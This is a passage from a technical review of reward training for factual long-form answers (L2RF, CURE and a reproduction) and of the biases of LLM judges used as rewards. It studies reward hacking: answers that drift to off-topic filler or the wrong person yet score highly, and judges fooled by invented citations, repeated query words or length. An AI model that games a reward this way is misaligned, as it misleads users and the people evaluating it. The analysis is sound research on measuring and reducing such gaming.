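| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained only for precision lost more comparisons than it won. Adding a small reward for detail lowered the win rate further but raised precision by almost five points, which was surprising because a model that makes more claims would normally be expected to make more mistakes. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less pertinent to the question. Such statements are easy to get right, so they increase both precision and detail.

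The relevance term reversed much of this. At λ = 0.01, it raised the win rate from 36.9% to 51.8%, but precision fell by 7.4 points and answers lost an average of 5.5 supported claims. If the lost claims were mostly irrelevant, the higher scores without the term were partly inflated. With no reward for detail, the term raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by only 1.6 points.

A stronger reward for detail brought the problem back. At λ = 0.1, doubling the number of supported claims in a long answer adds about 0.07 to the reward, not far below the 0.1 for winning the comparison. The model trained this way wrote 88% more supported claims than the untrained model, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 45.7% of the time.

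The ablation is the best evidence that a relevance judge affects training. Adding a small relevance term changed the win rate by more than ten points, and the improvement carried over from a small judge to a much stronger one. But both judges measured overall preference, so the win rates don't show how much of the improvement was in relevance. The evidence for relevance specifically is Chen and colleagues' own reading of the answers. They also report a single result for each reward, without estimating how much it would vary across training runs.

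### CURE's results by stage

CURE adds its training stages one at a time, so Liu and Wang could measure accuracy after each. Accuracy is the share of the model's listed claims that a web search supports. The untrained model is again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Model after | What the stage trains | LongFact | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 74.5% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Listing claims with confidence estimates | 85.1% | 51.5% |
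| GRPO with the judges only | Relevance, verifiability and faithfulness | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| DPO on confidence | Matching confidence to correctness | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| GRPO with the gated reward | Making supported claims | 90.2% | 65.9% |

On FactBench, accuracy was 78.1% after the judges-only stage, 82.5% after the confidence stage and 84.4% at the end.

The training stage that used only the judges' verdicts lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on LongFact and 2.3 on Biography. Its reward didn't depend on whether claims were true, so there was no particular reason for accuracy to rise. Accuracy may even fall when a model becomes more specific, because "The Harnsey Bridge opened in 1911" is easier to get wrong than "The Harnsey Bridge opened long ago". On biographies, the model's expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, also rose from 0.361 to 0.438.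 If a model is overconfident, more of its false claims may pass CURE's confidence threshold of 0.8.

Liu and Wang argue that the judges-only stage prepares for the later ones, because uncheckable claims add noise to the factuality reward and unfaithful claims would undermine the confidence stage. This is plausible, and accuracy rose sharply afterwards. But every training design they compared includes the judges-only stage, so the results don't show whether CURE would have done worse without it.

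They also found that the stage improved relevance substantially on FactBench, with smaller gains in verifiability and faithfulness. However, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the judge both for the training rewards and for measuring these improvements. The trained model may have learned to write claims that are easier to check, or only claims that this judge rates as easier to check, and we can't tell which from these measurements. Measuring with a different judge, like the one Chen and colleagues used for their final comparisons, would have been a better test.

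The largest gain after supervised fine-tuning came from the confidence stage, which raised accuracy on biographies by 15.5 points. In that stage, the better and worse versions of an answer contained the same claims and differed only in their stated confidence and the reasons for it. The training therefore taught the model mainly to recognise doubtful claims, which the confidence threshold can then remove, so much of CURE's improvement probably comes from leaving those claims out. Liu and Wang report that recall remained competitive with the untrained model's on FactRBench, a benchmark with reference lists of facts, so the answers did not become accurate simply by including very few claims.

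The gated reward added only 1.9 points on FactBench, 0.4 on LongFact and 1.2 on Biography. This may understate what the reward can do, because the confidence stage had already removed many errors. In a separate experiment on FactBench, Liu and Wang skipped the confidence stage and rewarded factuality and calibration together, keeping the gate. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 82.2% with four rollouts per question and to 83.9% with sixteen. About 95% of the confidence scores in this experiment were above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.8 could remove very little, and most of the gain must have come from better claims.

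CURE also worked on Qwen3-4B, a small model that already reasons before it answers. The model's accuracy on FactBench rose from 53.2% to 80.4%, though on biographies it reached only 24.6%. None of these experiments removes the relevance or verifiability judge alone from the gate, so they show that the whole method raises measured accuracy but not how much either judge contributes.

### Why CURE's lead over L2RF is uncertain

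Liu and Wang compare their final accuracies with those in L2RF's paper. CURE scores 7.3 points higher on FactBench, 10.8 higher on LongFact and 18.8 higher on Biography. But the two papers report very different scores for the same untrained model, so their results aren't directly comparable.

| Benchmark and method | Untrained | Trained | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
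| LongFact, L2RF | 60.0% | 79.4% | 19.4 | 48.5% |
| LongFact, CURE | 74.5% | 90.2% | 15.7 | 61.6% |
| Biography, L2RF | 25.9% | 47.1% | 21.2 | 28.6% |
| Biography, CURE | 45.7% | 65.9% | 20.2 | 37.2% |

L2RF gained slightly more points over its starting point than CURE did, but CURE removed a larger share of its initial errors. Neither measure shows which method is better, because the claims came from different sources.

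For L2RF, VeriScore extracts the claims from a finished answer. CURE writes its own list of claims, and Liu and Wang send that list directly to the fact-checker. A model that writes its own list also controls how facts are split into claims. It could list "Ada Pell designed the Harnsey Bridge" and "The designer of the Harnsey Bridge was Ada Pell" as two claims, and both would count. An extractor can also list the same fact twice, as the repeated claim about Jessie Mae Brown Beavers showed, but the policy has less control over that.

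Liu and Wang also regenerate malformed outputs up to three times and discard any question that still has no valid output. If those questions are harder than average, discarding them raises the score. Running the same extractor on both models' final answers to the same questions would give a much fairer comparison.

### Five methods on one base model

Amatya and colleagues removed many of these differences by training five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scoring them in the same way. CURE was not among them. Apart from L2RF, the methods were:

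- FLAME, which uses DPO on pairs of answers ranked by factual precision.
- FactAlign, which learns from labels for whole answers and individual sentences.
- KnowRL, which uses GRPO and gives some credit for declining to answer.
- FAITH, which adds an estimate of whether the model knows the answer to the prompt and to the reward.

The table gives factual precision on biographies and on Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions. The "relevant only" columns give no credit for irrelevant claims.

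| Model | Biographies | Biographies, relevant only | Alpaca-Fact | Alpaca-Fact, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| L2RF | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

No method was clearly better than the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its answers contained only 0.4 supported claims on average, so almost nobody would find them useful. L2RF had a statistically significant advantage of just 0.017 on biographies in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the number of supported claims. This advantage appeared only when irrelevant claims earned no credit, and it was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues slightly increased the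 number of supported claims required for full marks.

L2RF's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that calls for short answers, was 23.1%, compared with 41.6% for the untrained model. Accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning, so neither the factuality reward nor the relevance judge caused most of the drop.

The first L2RF run had left out the relevance term by mistake, which gave Amatya and colleagues a chance to measure its effect. They repeated the training with the term included and everything else unchanged:

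| Result | Without the relevance term | With the relevance term |
|---|---|---|
| Biography precision | 36.0% | 34.2% |
| Biography precision, relevant only | 31.6% | 30.1% |
| Alpaca-Fact precision | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| Alpaca-Fact precision, relevant only | 47.1% | 47.2% |

The relevant-only scores didn't improve compared with the ordinary ones, as they should have if the term had made the answers more relevant. The differences are small enough to be noise, especially since VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time when it scored the same answers twice. The term also made up only about a tenth of the average reward.

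### Filler claims and biographies of the wrong subject

Amatya and colleagues chose five biographies from the run without the relevance term, including the drifting answers about Diego Suarez and Rangi Te Kanawa. The table gives the factuality reward for each.

| Person in the request | What most of the answer described | Factuality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, garden designer | Garden designers in general | 0.93 |
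| Shaolin, humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of his first name and surname | 0.75 |
| Kubota Beisen, artist | Japanese art of the same period | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa, singer | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

Average precision on biographies in this run was 36.0%, so these answers received about twice the reward of a typical one. Restoring the relevance term wouldn't have ranked a typical answer above them. An on-topic biography with average precision that won its comparison would receive at most about 0.46, still well below the lowest of the five.

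Drifting off topic probably raises the reward most when the model has little information about the person. If it can write an accurate biography, changing the subject adds little. If it has almost no information, the fact-checker will penalize an invented biography, and an admission of ignorance produces no supported claims, so general information about gardens or Japanese art gets a higher reward than either. All five answers admitted that the model had little or no information about the person, which makes them less misleading than invented biographies, but the reward came from the material around the admission.

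These examples show that the reward can favour an irrelevant answer. They don't show that training made such answers more common. In fact, Amatya and colleagues' figures suggest that filler claims were already common in the untrained model:

| Model | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: filler claims | Alpaca-Fact: supported claims | Alpaca-Fact: filler claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 4.0 |
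| L2RF | 10.1 | 1.1 | 17.6 | 4.4 |

The filler figures count the supported claims that relevance filtering removed. L2RF's answers contained slightly fewer filler claims than the untrained model's on biographies and slightly more on Alpaca-Fact. At least one filler claim appeared in 36% of L2RF's biographies, which is at the low end of the 36% to 46% range (178 to 223 out of 490) for methods that gave long answers.

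Relevance filtering also had a mixed effect on precision. Among the models that gave long answers, L2RF had the smallest drop on biographies (4.1 points) and the largest on Alpaca-Fact (15.3 points).

Amatya and colleagues also found that L2RF's reward rises with the number of filler claims in a biography, with or without the relevance term. They describe this as reward hacking, but an answer with more supported claims of any kind usually gets a higher reward. To show that the policy learned to exploit the reward, they would need to find that filler claims increased during training, and the comparison with the untrained model gives little sign of that in this short run. Chen and colleagues' ablation is better evidence of hacking, because their model's precision rose as its win rate fell, and their reading of the answers supports that explanation.

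### Weighing the reproduction against the published gains

Amatya and colleagues gave L2RF much less training than it received in the original experiment:

| | Original L2RF | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO steps | About 3,700 | 400 |
| Parameters trained | All | A small adapter (LoRA, rank 32) |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| GPUs for training and generation | 40 | 2 or 3 |

A low-rank adapter keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. It usually needs a higher learning rate than full training, so keeping the published rate may have further weakened the shorter run. The average reward barely changed, measuring 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718 in successive blocks of 80 steps.

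This also explains why the test of the relevance term is inconclusive. If 400 steps with the whole reward hardly changed the model, removing one part of it was unlikely to make a visible difference. Amatya and colleagues claim only that they found no measurable benefit under their training budget. They also trained each method only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They didn't repeat the GPT-4o comparison in which the original relevance term had its largest effect.

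The small budget doesn't explain all the differences from the original experiment, however. In that experiment, supervised fine-tuning alone raised precision on AlpacaFact from 60.2% to 70.1%. Amatya and colleagues used the same released data for this stage and started from a similar score of 61.8%, but their model scored 61.6% after fine-tuning. On biographies, its precision rose only from 35.1% to 35.3%, compared with a gain of 10.6 points in the original. Shortening GRPO can't have caused these differences, because GRPO comes after fine-tuning.

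One possible cause is that the model didn't reliably use the format it had learned, which places written reasoning before the answer. No response was malformed during the 400 GRPO steps, but on the benchmarks only 83% of biographies and 60% of Alpaca-Fact answers had the right format. If the other answers skipped the reasoning, they would have lacked much of what fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The two teams also used different versions of the benchmarks and ran their web searches at different times. Amatya and colleagues don't determine which of these differences matters.

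A second independent test gives L2RF partial support. For *Only Say What You Know* (2026), researchers trained four models with a version of L2RF's reward as a baseline and measured the VeriScore F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100, over five benchmarks:

| Base model | Before | After training with L2RF's reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | +6.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | −0.67 |
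| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | +1.66 |

The gain on Llama-3.1-8B supports Chen and colleagues' finding that such training can make this model more factual. But the same reward did little for the Qwen models. These already reasoned before answering, while Llama first needed supervised training to do so. Some of Llama's improvement may therefore come from learning to reason, as it apparently did in the original L2RF experiment, where fine-tuning produced nearly half of the gain. Llama scored 68.10 with a simpler reward that gives a whole answer either full credit or none, almost the same as with L2RF. These results don't show whether answers became more relevant, because the F1 score gives full credit for filler claims.

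The reproduction therefore shows that L2RF's published gains are not easy to obtain from the released data with a short, inexpensive run. It also shows that the factuality term can give a high reward to an answer about the wrong subject, whatever the length of training. It doesn't refute the gains from the full-length run or the finding that the relevance term raised the win rate there. Testing those would require training all the parameters for the full number of steps, with and without the relevance term, and repeating each run several times. It would also require scoring the relevance of individual claims, since a win rate can rise for other reasons.

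## Leniency, strictness and bias in the verdicts

Measuring whether training makes answers more relevant requires a relevance judge, which will get some labels wrong. The harm depends on which kind of mistake it makes. A lenient judge makes mostly *false acceptances*, passing what should fail, while a strict judge makes mostly *false rejections*, failing what should pass.

| Judge | Example of a false acceptance | Example of a false rejection |
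|---|---|---|
| Verifiability judge | Calls "The Harnsey Bridge opened at an important time for the region" verifiable | Calls "The Harnsey Bridge opened in 1911" unverifiable |
| Relevance judge for single claims | Calls a fact about stone arches relevant to the bridge's history | Calls the name of the bridge's designer irrelevant |
| L2RF's pairwise judge | Prefers the policy's answer although its own is better | Prefers its own answer although the policy's is better |

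In training, false acceptances reward vagueness and padding, while false rejections teach the policy to leave out useful material.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers often summarise a judge by its agreement, the share of its verdicts that match human labels. Agreement doesn't show which kind of error is more common, and it can be high even for a useless judge. Suppose people label 80 of 100 claims verifiable and the other 20 uncheckable. The table compares three invented judges.

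| Judge | Verifiable claims accepted (of 80) | Uncheckable claims accepted (of 20) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0 |
| Strict | 60 | 0 | 80% | 0.55 |
| Lenient | 80 | 11 | 89% | 0.57 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its verdicts at random in the same proportions. The strict judge accepts 60% of the claims and people accept 80%, so by chance both would accept 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% and both would reject 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. That makes p<sub>e</sub> 0.56 and kappa (0.80 − 0.56)/0.44 = 0.55. The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0 because its observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

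Kappa exposes the useless judge, but it doesn't separate the strict judge from the lenient one. Only the two error rates do that.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports both agreement and kappa for 21 judges. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that extracts and checks claims during L2RF's training, agreed with 89.2% of the labels on RewardBench (kappa 0.77) but only 66.4% on JudgeBench (kappa 0.28), which has harder items with objectively correct answers. It ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench, a test of human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, so good results on one kind of judging are weak evidence of good results on another.

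On MT-Bench, all 21 judges had agreement between 79% and 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.77. Their agreement figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, so the low kappas probably also reflect how badly the judges handle ties.

### A human audit of relevance labels

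Amatya and colleagues tested the relevance labels that a language model had given to individual claims. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. The sample included 50 claims from each of six models, one untrained and five trained, and no more than one claim from any answer. Two hundred of the claims came from biographies and 100 from Alpaca-Fact.

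| Relevance labels compared | Claims | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator and the judge | 267 | 83.5% | 0.62 |
| Second annotator and the judge | 296 | 78.0% | 0.53 |
| The two annotators | 266 | 84.2% | 0.54 |
| The annotators' consensus and the judge | 224 | 86.2% | 0.62 |

The consensus covers only claims that both annotators labelled the same way. It excludes the 42 claims they disagreed on, which were probably the hardest, so the 86% figure overstates the judge's performance.

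The errors ran mostly in one direction. The consensus confirmed 99% of the judge's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. Amatya and colleagues don't give the underlying counts, but the following approximate ones reproduce all of these percentages and the kappa:

| | People say relevant | People say irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says relevant | 157 | 2 |
| Judge says irrelevant | 29 | 36 |

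On these counts, the judge rejected 29 of the 186 claims that annotators labeled relevant (16%) and accepted 2 of the 38 they labeled irrelevant (5%). It was stricter than the annotators, even though they had been told to choose "irrelevant" when unsure.

The researchers spread the sample as evenly as they could over the four combinations of the automatic labels (supported or unsupported, relevant or irrelevant), so these error rates don't apply to claims in general. This gave them enough "irrelevant" labels to study, but such labels are much rarer in ordinary answers. In the untrained model's biographies, the judge labelled only about 12% of the supported claims irrelevant. The next table shows the error rates at that proportion, assuming people would still confirm 99% and 55% of the labels.

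| | Consensus claims in the audit | With 12% of claims labelled irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 86% | 94% |
| Relevant claims rejected | 16% | 6% |
| Irrelevant claims accepted | 5% | 12% |

The judge would still make about six false rejections for every false acceptance, but it would accept a larger share of the irrelevant claims than the audit suggests. That share is very uncertain because it depends on about two claims in the sample.

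The audit found that the verdicts on whether web evidence supports a claim were also strict. The consensus confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels and 65% of the "unsupported" ones, where "unsupported" includes claims that the evidence didn't settle. Overall agreement was 84%, with a kappa of 0.65.

Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims. In one biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted bare song titles and labelled them supported. Such items are false acceptances by the extractor, and each one can raise an answer's score. Because the sample was balanced, this 8% is again not the rate in ordinary answers. The audit can't detect the extractor's false rejections, because the annotators saw only what it had extracted.

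### Judges that say yes too easily

The audited judge was strict, but much of the other evidence points towards leniency. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimates it for models that mark answers correct or incorrect. The estimate assumes that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P<sub>c</sub>, and otherwise says "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>, whatever the answer. The two error rates follow:

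$$\text{false acceptance} = (1-P_c)\,P_+ \qquad\qquad \text{false rejection} = (1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

| Judge | P<sub>c</sub> | P<sub>+</sub> | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

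Most of these judges, though not JudgeLM, tend to err toward a yes verdict. CURE's verifiability judge is the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, although its task is different.

Suppose the judge made errors at the same rates. An answer with 14 verifiable claims out of 20 should just fail CURE's threshold of 0.7, but its measured share would average 0.73, so it would often pass. An answer with 10 verifiable claims out of 20 would average 0.58 and rarely pass. Random leniency of this size would therefore make the threshold less precise but still useful.

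Leniency towards a particular kind of text is more dangerous, because a policy can learn to produce that text. *LLMs Can Be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi et al., 2024) found that models labelled irrelevant passages as relevant when the passages contained words from the query. An answer that drifts from the Harnsey Bridge to bridges in general could exploit this by repeating the bridge's name in every sentence. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes judges that accepted replies with no content.

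More recent models have similar weaknesses. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, took 500 pairs of right and wrong answers and had a language model add invented citations and scholarly jargon to only the wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer in 78.8% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 51.0%, which is about chance.

The researchers don't report accuracy on the same pairs without the citations, so some of these errors may have other causes. But a warning about such citations raised Gemma's accuracy to 74.8%, which suggests that the citations caused many of its errors. L2RF's relevance prompt may make this weakness worse by telling the judge not to verify facts. A policy could then win comparisons with impressive fabrications, although the separate fact-checker would penalise any that it extracted as claims and could not confirm.

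### Preference for the judge's own answer

Models may favour their own text because they recognise its style, or because the habits that shaped an answer also lead them to rate it highly. In L2RF the judge doesn't need to recognise its own style, since the prompt identifies which answer it wrote.

The effect of any preference for familiar text may change during training. The policy starts as the same model as the judge, so the two answers probably have a similar style at first. If training changes the policy's style, this preference would increasingly count against the policy's answers.

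It is difficult to separate this bias from a correct judgement that one's own answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore used pairs of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 tasks, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 out of ten. The researchers then took three measurements for each of the 20 models:

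1. How often it chose its own answer over an equally good one in both orders of presentation.
2. How often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer in both orders when other models had written both.
3. The difference between the two rates, which is its self-preference.

Scores ranged from +30.7 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −22.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. L2RF's judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored −6.0, so it slightly favoured other models' answers.

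In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a majority of three other models rated the judge's own answer as worse. On AlpacaEval questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own losing answer an average probability of 39.1% of being the better one. When they replaced its answer with a losing answer from another model, the probability was only 6.8 points lower, so most of the apparent self-preference was a general failure to recognise the worse answer. Across the experiments they reproduced, uncertainty about which answer was better accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

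One study finds that L2RF's judge has a small bias against its own text, and the other finds a small bias in favour of it. The judge's inaccuracy is a larger problem. Yang and colleagues also gave it 100 pairs in which one answer scored at least 2.5 points higher, and it chose the better answer only 77 times.

Neither result shows what happens when the prompt states who wrote what. In the closest test, a control experiment, Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review verdicts described either as its own or as another model's. Claude's accuracy differed by at most 0.8 points between the two descriptions. This is mildly reassuring, but Claude is a far stronger model than L2RF's judge, and it was reviewing verdicts rather than answers.

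Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on requirements that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Self-preference was much worse when judges compared two answers, as they do in L2RF, than when they scored each answer or checked each requirement separately.

On programming tests, most judges that gave separate yes-or-no verdicts, as CURE's verifiability judge does, wrongly passed their own failed outputs more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own, but its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so this ratio compares small error rates. CURE's judge could be similarly lenient because Liu and Wang's main policy starts from the same model as the judge.

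L2RF's prompt includes an instruction to avoid bias towards either answer. A similar general instruction had little effect in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), where models instructed to be "neutral and unbiased" still favoured candidates and technologies aligned with themselves. That experiment didn't involve judging answers, so it is only indirect evidence. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores possible remedies in the style of the answers and the data used for a judge's later training, rather than in the prompt.

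### Order and length

The policy's answer is always A in L2RF's prompt, so a preference for one position or letter affects every comparison in the same way.

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by presenting each MT-Bench pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the answer in position A half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from this by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-4o by 4.5, and Qwen 3 8B, the smallest model in the test, by 19.2, so Qwen favoured one position in about 69% of its comparisons. Qwen also gave nearly the same verdicts when it repeated the test in the same order, with a reliability of 0.992, so repeating a judgement without swapping the answers won't reveal position bias.

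L2RF's judge was not among the 21 models, but the equal-quality pairs of Yang and colleagues allow an estimate of how often its verdict depends on the order of the answers. When other models had written both answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the designated one in both orders only 8.0% of the time. The designation was arbitrary, so the model probably chose the other answer in both orders about as often. Its verdict must have depended on the order in the remaining 84% or so of pairs.

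This estimate applies to close comparisons made using a prompt that asked only for a letter. L2RF's relevance judge explains its criteria first, which may make it more consistent. Even so, the order of similar answers could decide many verdicts, and we don't know which position the judge favours. It would be lenient if it favours A and strict if it favours B.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Long answers can look more thorough, and L2RF's judge can choose completeness as a criterion. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* also lists a related bias towards concrete details such as numbers and technical terms. This bias could help a policy trained for factual detail win comparisons even when the details don't answer the question.

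Two measurements of length bias seem to disagree. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). They warn that this result covers only one prompt and one measure. The correlation also doesn't control for quality, so a preference for length could go unnoticed if the longer answers were worse.

Yin and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers to test whether judges prefer a longer answer regardless of its correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b chose correctly about 95% of the time, and Gemma 4 26B did so 76.4% of the time. Some of Gemma's errors may be mistakes in mathematics, but its accuracy rose to 91.6% after it reviewed its verdicts for length bias, so length probably caused many of them. A small judge like L2RF's may well be vulnerable too, although neither study tested it.

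### Warning the judge

Yin and colleagues tested warnings like the length warning in L2RF's prompt by adding a description of one bias to the judge's instructions. They also tried a second pass, in which the judge checks its verdict for that bias and then decides again. The figures for order are the percentage of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders, and the others are accuracy.

| Bias | Judge | No warning | Warning | Second pass |
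|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Length | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Order | Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 |
| Order | gpt-oss-120b | 80.0 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| Order | Gemma 4 26B | 83.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| Invented citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Invented citations | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
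| Invented citations | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

Warning the judge about length changed accuracy by about one point, and lowered it slightly for two of the three models. L2RF's instruction on length therefore can't be relied on. Warning the judge about order raised accuracy by three to four points for two models and lowered it for the third.

Warnings about invented citations worked much better than the second pass, correcting 62 of the 106 errors that Claude had made without a warning, compared with 28. In the second pass, Claude typically noticed that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still found no bias because the answer was relevant to the question. The warning gave Claude a reason to discount the citation before it reached a verdict.

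The second pass improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias tested. It worked best when the judge was told which bias to look for. When Claude was told to look for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on the length test was 94.8%, hardly better than with no second pass. The method needs extra calls to the judge for every rollout, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may be less able to criticise its own verdicts than these larger models.

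### Swapping, separate criteria and other judges

Judging each pair in both orders reduces order bias. In an earlier result that Norman and colleagues cite, it raised a judge's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. Pombal and colleagues call the result a tie if the two runs pick different winners. L2RF could do the same by saving the judge's own answer, running the comparison in both orders and giving half the reward for a tie. If order decides most close cases for its judge, many comparisons would end as ties, making the relevance term less informative but also less misleading. Swapping the order can't remove a preference for length or invented citations, because these stay with the answer in either position.

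To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these won the comparison. In four models with high self-preference, the bias fell by an average of 31.5%. It fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the other three averaged about 19%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a single overall verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly.

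Separate criteria would also let L2RF's reward use only the relevance verdict, so an answer wouldn't lose for being less detailed than the judge's. Nobody has tested this as a factuality reward, and Yang and colleagues didn't try the method on L2RF's judge, which had no positive self-preference to reduce.

Using a different model as judge prevents the judge from favoring its own text, but the change helps only if the new judge is good at the task. On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o, which Chen and colleagues used for their final comparisons, had a kappa of only 0.31 on JudgeBench, though it agreed with 83.2% of human preferences on MT-Bench.

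This doesn't overturn the gains in win rate that Chen and colleagues attributed to the relevance term. Random errors push a win rate towards 50%, so they would usually make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one. A shared bias is harder to rule out, because GPT-4o's verdicts might be biased towards the same styles as the training judge's.

Norman and colleagues recommend checking a judge before use by reporting kappa, swapping the answers, repeating the test at least three times and using at least two benchmarks. For a judge used as a reward, a human-labelled sample of the policy's own claims would be more informative. Researchers should keep the labels in their ordinary proportions, or record how they changed those proportions, so that they can calculate the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

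Panels of judges can also reduce errors. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five models from different families. On the tests with checkable requirements, the panel was at least as accurate as its members and had less self-preference, though some remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of model families.

A panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 19% of off-topic answers. If their errors are independent, a majority accepts

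$$3(0.19)^2(0.81) + (0.19)^3 \approx 0.095$$

or 9.5% of them. If all three fall for the same answers, the rate stays at 19%. In the earlier example of CURE's gate, drifting into an account of stone arches earned more on average than staying on topic once the judge accepted more than 8.6% of such answers. Even three independent judges with this error rate would not be enough to remove that incentive.

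## How the wording of a prompt changes the verdict

A judge's error rates depend on its prompt as well as the model. If an edit to the prompt leaves the task unchanged but changes a verdict, the judge must be wrong under one of the wordings. Other edits change what the judge should accept, so some verdicts should change too.

| Change | Example | Should verdicts change? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Verifiable" becomes "possible to check" | No |
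| Order | An exception moves to the top of the prompt | No |
| Criteria | If-then claims no longer count as verifiable | Yes, for if-then claims |
| Worked examples | New claims illustrate the same rules | No, unless they settle something the rules leave open |
| Answer format | A score from 1 to 5 replaces yes or no | The scores measure something finer, but clear cases should keep their order |
| Explanation | The judge explains before its verdict instead of after | No |
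| Rule for unsure cases | "If unsure, answer no" | Yes, for unsure cases |

Rewording a prompt can easily change the task by accident. *Are Large Language Models Good Fact Checkers* (2023) lists three prompts for finding claims worth checking. One asks whether the claim is "a verifiable statement" and another whether it is "check-worthy". "The Harnsey Bridge is a structure" is verifiable, but hardly anyone would think it worth checking. A judge that gives the two prompts different answers may therefore be answering both correctly.

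### Asking the same question in other words

In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) had 15 researchers and 15 language models write prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Each followed the same guidelines and wrote three prompts, one for a yes-or-no label, one for a grade from 0 to 3, and one for a choice between two passages. Three judges then used the 72 prompts that worked, and Arabzadeh and Clarke compared the results with official human labels.

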